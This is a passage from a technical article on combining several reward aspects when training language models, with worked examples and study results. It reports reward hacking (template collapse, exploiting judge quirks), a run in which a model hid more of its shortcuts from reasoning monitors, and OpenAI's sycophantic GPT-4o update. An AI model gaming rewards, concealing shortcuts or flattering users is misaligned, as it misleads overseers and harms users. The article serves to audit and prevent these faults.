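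Yuan and colleagues argue that a fixed sum can create this trap even when every reward in it is meaningful, but their results suggest that the sum is only part of the cause. When they trained the same Qwen model on the same equally weighted rewards with Proximal Policy Optimization, accuracy fell only from 55.9 to 54.3. Under GRPO, the accuracy of a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, rose from 8.5 to 15.9. The main results come from single runs, so we don't know how often the collapse would recur.

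Correlated rewards were much less of a problem. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen on helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from a single reward model, all three scores rose by 18 to 23 points. An auditor should therefore focus most on the aspects that correlate weakly or negatively with the rest.

### When more weight produced a lower score

Giving more weight to a falling aspect, as a designer may want to do, seems to have backfired in a case that Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) report in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*.

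They trained language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams, and scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on three aspects. Syntax is the average over 16 rules, such as requiring every branching point to have a matching point where the branches rejoin. Readability combines 15 measures of complexity. Fidelity compares the diagram with a reference diagram in seven ways. Invalid diagrams received a reward of −1.

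The researchers first trained the models on example diagrams, then with Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a method related to GRPO that also compares responses to the same prompt, here four at a time. They weighted the aspects either equally or with 60% on one and 20% on each of the others. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's scores on 105 new descriptions, counting only valid diagrams.

| Training | Syntax | Readability | Fidelity | Valid diagrams |
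|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| 60% on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| 60% on readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| 60% on fidelity | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

In each of the last three rows, the aspect with extra weight scored lower than it did with equal weights. Syntax fell most, from 0.926 (about 1.2 broken rules per diagram) to 0.662 (about 5.4). The model had come to produce similar, poor diagrams whatever the description.

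From the published figures, we can calculate that the reward with 60% on syntax averages −0.39 on the test descriptions for the model trained only on examples and 0.32 for the model trained on that reward. The total rose because many more diagrams were valid, so a designer who watched only the total would have missed the fall in syntax from 0.824 to 0.662. Validity was in effect a fourth aspect and should be logged separately. Harder descriptions entering the syntax average probably don't explain the fall, since the equal-weight model produced even more valid diagrams and scored 0.926 on syntax.

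#### Two explanations and some doubts

Rombach and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. The first is that when one aspect dominates the reward, the comparison within a group depends mainly on differences in that aspect. If that aspect is syntax, a model that has already learned from examples may produce four diagrams with very similar syntax, so the comparison is mostly noise and the policy drifts. The second is that syntax, readability and fidelity are all properties of the same diagram, so rewarding one heavily may disrupt the structure that all three depend on.

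Both mechanisms are plausible, but the study doesn't isolate either. Logging the spread of syntax within each group would have given direct evidence about the first.

The weights may not have caused the whole drop. Qwen 2.5 14B, the other model in the study, scored 0.881 on syntax with the extra weight and 0.888 without it. Llama's score also fell sharply under equal weights, to 0.664, when the researchers skipped the training on examples.

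Differences between training runs may also be large. Rombach and colleagues included two versions of the equal-weight reward that were mathematically identical but used separate code. With training on examples, Llama's syntax scores under the two versions were 0.869 and 0.926. Without it, they were 0.839 and 0.664, a gap of 0.175. By comparison, the gap the researchers attribute to the weights is 0.264. Their significance tests compare diagrams from two finished models, so the tests don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

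The study tested only one unequal ratio of weights, 3:1:1, and acknowledges that gentler ones might work. It is good evidence that raising an aspect's weight does not reliably raise its score, but weaker evidence that doing so lowers the score.

Another of their runs shows why the log should include the spread. When they removed the penalty for invalid diagrams, Qwen's readability score rose to 0.964, and 104 of the 105 diagrams were valid. Its syntax score was 0.750, with a standard deviation of only 0.002 across the descriptions. The model had found one simple template and used it for nearly all of them. The near-zero spread makes this obvious, while the readability score and the number of valid diagrams both suggest success.

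### A new signal that diluted an old one

A designer can also weaken an aspect without changing its weight, by adding another reward. OpenAI believes that something like this contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but the company thinks that together they weakened its primary reward signal. One change added a signal from users' ratings, which can favour agreeable responses.

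OpenAI published no weights, so we can only illustrate the effect. Suppose the primary signal was the whole reward, and the designer adds a second signal with the same spread and the same weight. If the two signals have a correlation of r, the correlation between the primary signal and the new total is:

√((1 + r) / 2)

Before the change, this correlation was 1. If the two signals are uncorrelated, it falls to 0.71. If they correlate at −0.3, because users sometimes dislike what the primary signal rewards, it falls to 0.59.

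Adding a second signal to the reward can reverse how training changes a behaviour that neither signal measures directly. Suppose sycophancy correlates at −0.3 with the primary signal and 0.5 with user approval, and the two signals are uncorrelated. With the primary signal alone, the first update would make responses less sycophantic. Once user approval is added, sycophancy correlates with the total at (−0.3 + 0.5) / √2 ≈ 0.14, so the first update would make them more sycophantic. The primary signal is as good as before, and a chart of its average might show little change, but a direct measure of sycophancy would rise.

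OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked it. The company's published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, and its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model.

The evaluations that OpenAI did run generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the favourable results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

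The trial with users was a poor safeguard against this fault, because OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the reward. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well in such a trial, whether or not its answers are good for them. The log should therefore include a behaviour that the reward does not measure, and the auditor should choose it by asking what the newest reward signal might encourage.

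OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

### When the score improves but the behaviour does not

The policy can learn to improve a logged score without improving the behaviour it is meant to measure. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

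The risk is greatest when the scorer relies on the model's own account of what it did, but it also arises when the scorer sees only a messy record. In the five-part reward from *What Broke & Why*, the software gave the scoring function the text of the response and the correct answer but no structured record of the agent's actions, so the developers had to extract evidence of cost and redundancy from the text.

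A finished model can score higher on the reward model used to train it without behaving better. Yuan and colleagues found that helpfulness, correctness and coherence had all improved, but they used the same reward model for training and testing. The test prompts were new, so the model had not simply memorised good answers. However, it could have learned to exploit the reward model's quirks, which would also have raised the scores.

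An auditor can look for this by saving responses to the same prompts from several points in training and having people score a sample of them. The raters should see early and late responses unlabelled and in random order, so that they apply the same standards to both. If the training judge's harmlessness score has risen by a point and the raters see no change, the policy has probably learned to raise the score without becoming less harmful. A second model judge would be cheaper than human raters, but it may miss the same faults as the first, as the study of nine judges with correlated errors suggests. People also miss faults, especially flattery and shortcuts that leave no trace in the response. To detect shortcuts, the auditor needs a record of what the model did, such as the files it changed or the tools it called.

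## Choose a remedy that fits the fault

Rombach and colleagues' results suggest that the obvious repair, raising the weight on a failing aspect, can backfire. Designers should first work out why the aspect is failing, because different faults need different remedies. The pairings in this table are our own, though researchers have tested most of the remedies in training.

| Fault | Sign in the audit | Remedy | Main drawback |
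|---|---|---|---|
| An aspect has the wrong influence | Effective weights differ from the intended shares | Rescale the scores or change the weights | Changes the exchange rates between aspects |
| The scorer measures an aspect poorly | Low reliability, or scores that people dispute | Improve the scorer before raising the weight | More expensive scoring |
| An easy aspect dominates a hard one | One average rises while the other falls | Reward the easy aspect only when the hard one is satisfactory, or adapt the weights | Little to learn from when every response fails |
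| An aspect must reach a minimum | People reject any response below some level | A constraint or a conjunctive rule | Unstable training, or good responses rejected by mistake |
| The right trade-off is still unsettled | Users disagree, or the policy on safety may change | Keep the scores separate, or train for several weightings | More computation |

### Rescale the scores or improve the scorer

In the running example, weights of about 0.32, 0.60 and 0.08 would give each aspect its intended influence, as calculated earlier. They are suitable only if the designer did not mean the original weights as exchange rates between the aspects.

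Changing the weights may not be enough to fix a policy that has found an easy way to earn points. In the mathematics experiment where accuracy collapsed, Yuan and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. The model's accuracy was 45.9%, better than the 37.5% with equal weights but below the 55.9% it had before training. Under the new weights, a short, well-formatted wrong answer still earns 1.5 points, the same as a correct answer that fails on both format and length.

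A noisy aspect needs a better scorer before it gets more weight. In the running example, the first small update lowers true harmlessness slightly, and the weight on harmlessness would have to rise from 0.3 to more than 0.52 for that update to raise it. If the designer set the weight to 0.9, the composite's reliability would fall from 0.86 to 0.77, and harmlessness would contribute 54% of the error variance. Averaging four independent scorings of harmlessness would bring reliability back to 0.85, but it would not correct a bias that the judge repeats every time. Because the weight had tripled, the policy would also have three times as much to gain from exploiting such a bias.

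### Make the easy reward conditional on the hard one

Liu and colleagues describe a way to stop a policy from collecting easy points while it fails at something harder. If r_k is the easy reward, r_l the hard one and t a threshold, the designer replaces r_k with:

r_k if r_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

For the invented group of four responses, this could mean counting approval only when harmlessness is at least 5. The dangerous response (9, 2, 9) then loses the 1.8 points it earned for approval, so its composite drops from 6.9 to 5.1. Its GRPO advantage falls from +1 to −1.33, and the decent response's (7, 7, 6.5) rises from +1 to +1.49.

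Liu and colleagues compared making the easy aspect's reward conditional with giving it a smaller weight. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and a length reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. In some runs, the model received the length reward only if its answer was correct. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, in per cent. Before this training, the model was right 68.0% of the time and exceeded the limit 54.2% of the time.

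| Length reward | Its weight | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: too long | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 1 | 68.3 | 0.9 | 68.8 | 0.2 |
| Unconditional | 0.25 | 68.8 | 2.1 | 69.3 | 1.6 |
| Conditional | 1 | 68.3 | 10.7 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 70.6 | 20.2 | 71.2 | 13.8 |

Cutting the weight on length to a quarter raised accuracy by only half a point. Conditioning at full weight did not improve average accuracy under GRPO but added 1.6 points under GDPO, the variant that normalises each reward separately. Accuracy was highest when Liu and colleagues combined conditioning with the low weight, but 14% to 20% of answers were too long. They write that conditioning forces the model to maximise the prioritised reward first. That claim seems too strong for gains of this size.

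Conditioning did make the effect of the weights more predictable. As Liu and colleagues lowered the weight from 1 to 0.25 in steps, the share of overlong answers under GRPO rose steadily from 10.7% to 14.6%, 17.1% and 20.2%. With the unconditional reward, the share stayed near 1% until the last step, so the designer had almost no control over the trade-off.

#### When every response fails

Rewarding length only when an answer is correct removes information about length from incorrect answers. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct one. Every answer in such a group gets zero for both correctness and length, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in 85% of groups.

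Losing the length signal on problems the model can't solve may be a benefit. An unconditional reward teaches the model to be brief on those problems, which may discourage the long attempts that would eventually succeed. The results fit this explanation. With conditioning at full weight, the share of overlong answers under GRPO rose from 2.1% to 29.2% on AIME, the hardest benchmark, but only from 0.5% to 2.7% on MATH, the easiest. Accuracy on AIME also rose, from 50.2% to 53.3%, although it was 55.4% before training.

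If format were rewarded only when the answer is correct, a model that never solves anything would never learn to present its answers properly. The designer could teach the format with examples first, or introduce the condition only once the model succeeds fairly often.

A graded score for the hard aspect also helps. If harmlessness has its own term in the sum, responses scoring 2 and 4 for harmlessness still differ by 0.6 points, even though neither earns anything for approval. Alternatively, the designer could multiply the approval score by harmlessness divided by 10, so the reward for approval shrinks gradually instead of vanishing at a threshold.

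### Adapt the weights during training

Conditioning requires the designer to know in advance which aspect will suffer. Yuan and colleagues' Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP) instead recalculates the weights as training proceeds. It tracks a smoothed mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ for each aspect, and the latest change in that mean, dᵢ. With the settings for the mathematics task, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it computes:

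Sᵢ = ln(1 + exp(5(m̄ − mᵢ)))

Vᵢ = 1 + sᵢ / mᵢ

Pᵢ = ln(1 + exp(−5dᵢ))

wᵢ = K SᵢVᵢPᵢ / (S₁V₁P₁ + … + S_K V_K P_K)

Here m̄ is the average of the K means. S is large for an aspect that lags behind the others, V for one whose scores vary a lot relative to their mean, and P for one that is stagnating or getting worse. Multiplying the three gives the most weight to aspects with several of these problems, and the last line makes the weights average 1.

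At step 35 of the fixed-weight run, accuracy averaged 0.258 and the other two rewards about 0.59. If we treat all three as pass or fail and ignore recent changes, the formula gives accuracy a weight of 2.1 and the others 0.46 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer then earns 0.9 points instead of 2, and a correct answer that fails on both format and length earns 2.1 instead of 1.

The formula has weaknesses. For a pass-or-fail reward, s/m equals √((1 − m)/m), so V is largely another measure of how low the average is. Noise in a graded score also increases s, so an aspect with an unreliable scorer can get extra weight. An aspect will also keep a large weight throughout training if its average is low because the task is nearly impossible.

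#### Reading the results table

Yuan and colleagues tested AMRP with the same Qwen model and the same three problem sets as the fixed-weight run. They also tried two versions of DRBO, an earlier method for changing weights during training. One favours the aspects improving fastest, and the other favours those with the lowest scores.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
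|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO, favouring fast improvement | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The averages in the last column hide the failure that AMRP is meant to fix. AMRP has the lowest average of the four trained models, but it is the only one that is more accurate than the untrained model.

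Whether AMRP is better depends on how much the designer values accuracy. If format and length share the remaining weight equally, AMRP beats the fixed weights only when accuracy gets more than about 51% of the weight, and it beats the better version of DRBO only above about 73%. An average that gives accuracy one third of the weight is a poor summary for anyone who mainly wants correct answers. But a designer whose software can't read badly formatted answers would worry about a format score of 70.2.

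Such a designer would want to know how many answers are both correct and properly formatted. The averages don't show this directly, but the results for each set of problems put limits on it. On the set of 500, for example, 86.6% of AMRP's answers were correct and 93.2% were properly formatted, so at least 79.8% were both. Averaged over the three sets, the share is at least 39% for AMRP and at most 37.5% for the fixed weights, so AMRP does better on this measure too. The share for the better version of DRBO is between 47% and 51%, which could be above or below AMRP's.

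The improvement depends heavily on the training algorithm. AMRP raised accuracy by 23 points over fixed weights under GRPO, but by only 4.7 under GDPO and 3.5 under Proximal Policy Optimization. Most of the 23-point gain therefore comes from avoiding a collapse that was far milder under the other two algorithms.

The settings also matter. When Yuan and colleagues varied them one at a time, accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7%. The default settings gave the best result, and two of the alternatives fell slightly below the untrained model. The 60.7% may be somewhat optimistic, because these scores come from the same test problems as the main results.

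AMRP's best results came from questions that the model had to answer with citations. On the set where Llama 3.1 8B's correctness had fallen to 14.8 under fixed weights, AMRP's adaptive weights produced higher scores for both correctness, at 65.3, and citations, at 77.0 compared with 71.7.

### Rebalance a long rubric

Rubrics raise the same problem with many more criteria. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of criteria that good responses already satisfy. A judge compares the responses to a prompt in pairs and scores each response from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The response with the higher weighted sum wins the comparison. A response's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins and how clearly it wins them.

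Focal Reward first calculates these rewards with ordinary weights. It then averages each criterion's scores over the group, counting high-reward responses more heavily, and divides by 10. This gives the criterion's saturation, P. Ignoring a small constant, the new weights are proportional to:

w × (1 − P)²

and have the same total as before. The method then recalculates the rewards from the scores it already has. Squaring makes the change drastic: if two equally weighted criteria have saturations of 0.9 and 0.5, the second ends up with 25 times the weight of the first.

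Huang and colleagues trained three Qwen models and tested them on six benchmarks of writing, general questions, science and health. Their best version beat the strongest fixed weighting by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average. For the smallest model on general prompts, the pass rate on hard criteria rose from 39.2% to 47.4%, while the pass rate on easy criteria barely changed, from 88.6% to 88.2%. Responses also became about a fifth shorter. The gain depends on updating the weights. With the weights frozen at their initial values, the smallest model scored 46.0 on the four general benchmarks, compared with 48.6 for the full method and 46.1 for fixed equal weights.

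Focal Reward could be dangerous for an aspect that rarely fails. Suppose seven of eight responses score 10 for harmlessness and one scores 0, while creativity averages 5. If all eight responses count equally, harmlessness has a saturation of 0.875. Focal Reward then changes two equal weights of 1 to about 0.12 for harmlessness and 1.88 for creativity, so one extra point of creativity outweighs ten points of harmlessness. A designer should exclude such aspects from the reweighting and protect them separately.

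#### Add the aspects one at a time

In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed when each aspect enters the reward. They scored responses on 15 aspects, including reasoning, creativity, helpfulness and ethical compliance. In a short trial run with all 15, they ranked the aspects by difficulty, treating an aspect as hard if its score improved little or fluctuated a lot. They then began training with the hardest and added the others one by one, without dropping any.

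STAGE adds the next aspect when every active aspect's average score is close to its best so far in that stage, or after 100 steps if that hasn't happened. The scores don't have to be high, so an aspect stuck at a low level also meets the condition.

STAGE gives more weight to a response's lower-scoring aspects within each stage. With scores rᵢ between 0 and 1, the weights are proportional to exp(1 − rᵢ). A response scoring 1 and 0 on two aspects gets a weighted average of 0.27, while one scoring 0.5 on both gets 0.5. STAGE can therefore distinguish two responses that a plain average would score equally. Focal Reward can't do this directly, because it applies the same weights to every response in a group.

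Tong and colleagues trained two models and tested them on 16 benchmarks. On the smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, STAGE averaged 44.8, compared with 39.3 for training on all 15 aspects from the start. On Llama3-8B, the averages were 62.9 and 57.6.

Most of the gain in these averages comes from two test sets based on OR-Bench, a benchmark of needless refusals. On Qwen3-0.6B, STAGE raised the scores on these sets from 54.3 to 89.0 and from 5.5 to 63.9. Without the two sets, STAGE averages 40.3 and ordinary training 40.7. On Llama3-8B, STAGE still leads by about one point without them. A version that kept the adaptive weights but dropped the difficulty ranking and the rule for moving on reached 88.2 and 51.5 on the two sets, so the weighting within each response may matter more than the timing.

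The order in which aspects enter the reward is also a concern. Ethical compliance was in the easiest group, so it was added near the end, and for most of training the model could become less ethical without penalty. A designer could avoid this by including safety aspects in the reward from the start.

Focal Reward seems better suited to rubrics that change from prompt to prompt, because it needs no fixed list of aspects. STAGE needs such a list and a trial run, but it protects weak aspects within each response. The two papers used different models, judges and benchmarks, so we can't tell from their reported gains which works better.

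### Enforce a minimum

Adaptive weights shift effort towards weak aspects but don't guarantee that any aspect reaches a particular level. A designer who needs a minimum can apply it to the policy's average or to each response.

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known method based on a constraint. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, called the cost. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, describe it, the policy must maximise helpfulness, minus the usual penalty for drifting, while keeping the cost at or below zero. Training handles the limit with a multiplier, λ, and rewards the policy with:

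helpfulness − λ × cost

λ rises when the cost is above the limit, which gives safety more weight, and falls when the cost is below it, which gives helpfulness more weight. The objective is still a weighted sum at any moment, but training adjusts the weight until the policy meets the limit. A constraint can therefore enforce a minimum average, which no fixed scalar reward can express.

In the running example, the designer might require an average harmlessness of 7.5, up from 7 now. The weight on harmlessness starts at 0.3 and keeps rising. True harmlessness begins to improve once the weight passes 0.52, a threshold the designer doesn't need to calculate beforehand.

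The drawback is that the policy and the multiplier λ change together, so λ may adjust too late and then overshoot. Li and colleagues consider Safe RLHF more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF, and report that its answers are often harmless but unhelpful.

A limit on the average also allows individual failures. When Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with Safe RLHF, average helpfulness rose from 2.33 to 5.02 and average harmlessness barely changed, from 1.78 to 1.83. If zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, as it does in the constraint, that average was safe, but only 68% of the responses were harmless.

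Li and colleagues' own method drops the constraint. For each aspect, it calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves that aspect fastest. It then rescales the gradients and combines them into a direction that improves every aspect, if one exists. On the same data, average helpfulness rose to 7.48 and the share of harmless responses to 84%. In theory, a small step in this direction doesn't improve one aspect at the expense of the other. But the method doesn't let the designer set a minimum for either aspect, and 16% of responses were still harmful.

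#### The cost of strict rules

If every response has to be safe, the designer needs a rule for individual responses. Psychometricians object to conjunctive rules, which require passing every check, because their errors accumulate. If three checks each wrongly fail 10% of good responses, and the errors are independent, only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of good responses pass all three. With 20 such checks, 12% would pass.

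GRPO turns these mistakes into strong penalties. If every response in a group is good but only 73% pass, each wrongly failed response gets an advantage of −1.64 and each of the others gets +0.61. Training then discourages the 27% that failed, even though they are good.

Responses whose true scores are near the minimum are the most likely to be placed on the wrong side of it. If scoring errors follow a normal distribution, with the running example's typical error of 0.35 points, a response whose true harmlessness is 5.2 would score below a minimum of 5 about 29% of the time. A response with a true score of 7 would almost never do so.

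One remedy is to repeat any check that a response fails and reject the response only if it fails both times. If errors are independent, each check would then wrongly reject just 1% of good responses, and 97% would pass all three. But bad responses would also get a second chance. If each check wrongly passes 10% of responses that fail on its aspect, the share of responses with one fault that pass all three would rise from 8% to 19%. This may be acceptable for format, but a designer might prefer rejecting more good responses to letting more dangerous advice through.

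The designer can also limit strict rules to the few aspects that need them. Huang and colleagues tested one rule that let hard requirements veto a response and another that emphasised the lowest-scoring criterion. Both averaged less than plain weighted sums on all three models, with the strict rules at about 61 and the sums at about 66 on the largest. But the benchmarks measured general quality, so they don't show whether the strict rules prevented more serious failures.

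### Leave the trade-off open

Sometimes the designer doesn't yet know the right weights, or expects different users to want different ones. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues mathematically that building one weighting into a model is then a disadvantage. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies each response's probability by exp(R/λ), the tilt described earlier, where λ is now the strength of the penalty for drifting. As λ shrinks, the model produces little except the response best under the training weights. If other weights favour a different response, the model will do worse under them than a system that can still choose among all the responses.

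A small example shows how much reward can be lost. Suppose a model gives the dangerous response (9, 2, 9) and the decent response (7, 7, 6.5) equally often. A designer trains it with weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.25 for harmlessness and 0.25 for approval, which score the dangerous response slightly higher, at 7.25 to 6.875. With λ = 0.1, the trained model gives the dangerous response 98% of the time. If the company then adopts the post-incident weights from the earlier example, which score the decent response at 6.95 and the dangerous one at 5.5, the trained model averages only 5.53.

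Gans compares the trained model with an ideal system that always finds the best response, which makes the alternative look better than it would be in practice. A fairer comparison has each model write four responses and picks the best one under the new weights. The original model's four responses include the decent one 94% of the time, while the trained model's include it only 9% of the time. Even in this comparison, the company would have lost most of its ability to change course.

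Choosing among responses afterwards requires several responses to every prompt, and it can't find a good one that the model almost never writes. Gans accepts that building the weights into training can be better when the goal is stable and the reward measures it well, or when generating many candidates would be too slow or expensive. If the weights are uncertain but training is unavoidable, Gans recommends a stronger penalty for drifting, so that the model keeps more variety in its responses.

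For safety, Gans suggests training a separate scorer to estimate the probability that a response is acceptable, and choosing the threshold for blocking later. If letting a dangerous answer through is 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the system should block any answer with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the company changes its view of how bad each error is, it can move the threshold without retraining either model. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, which is another reason to improve a poor scorer first.

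A designer can also prepare for several weightings during training. One version of Li and colleagues' method rescales the aspects' gradients to the same length, then adds them using a chosen set of weights, producing one model for each set. Rewarded Soups trains one model per aspect and averages the models' parameters in the desired proportions. The designer can then create a new compromise without further training, but the averaged model may be worse than one trained for that compromise.

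Tan, Li and colleagues compared these approaches on Llama-3.1-8B in *Beyond Compromise* (2026), weighting helpfulness and harmlessness equally. A model judge gave Rewarded Soups an average of 6.2 out of 10, Li and colleagues' gradient method 7.0 and the new method 7.5. The new method handles conflicts between aspects by reducing the penalty for harming one when the others gain enough. Tan and colleagues present this as a temporary concession that leads to better compromises later, and the helpfulness and harmlessness scores were both higher than with the gradient method. But the same compensation let the dangerous response tie with the decent one, so a designer should exempt from it any aspect that has to reach a minimum.
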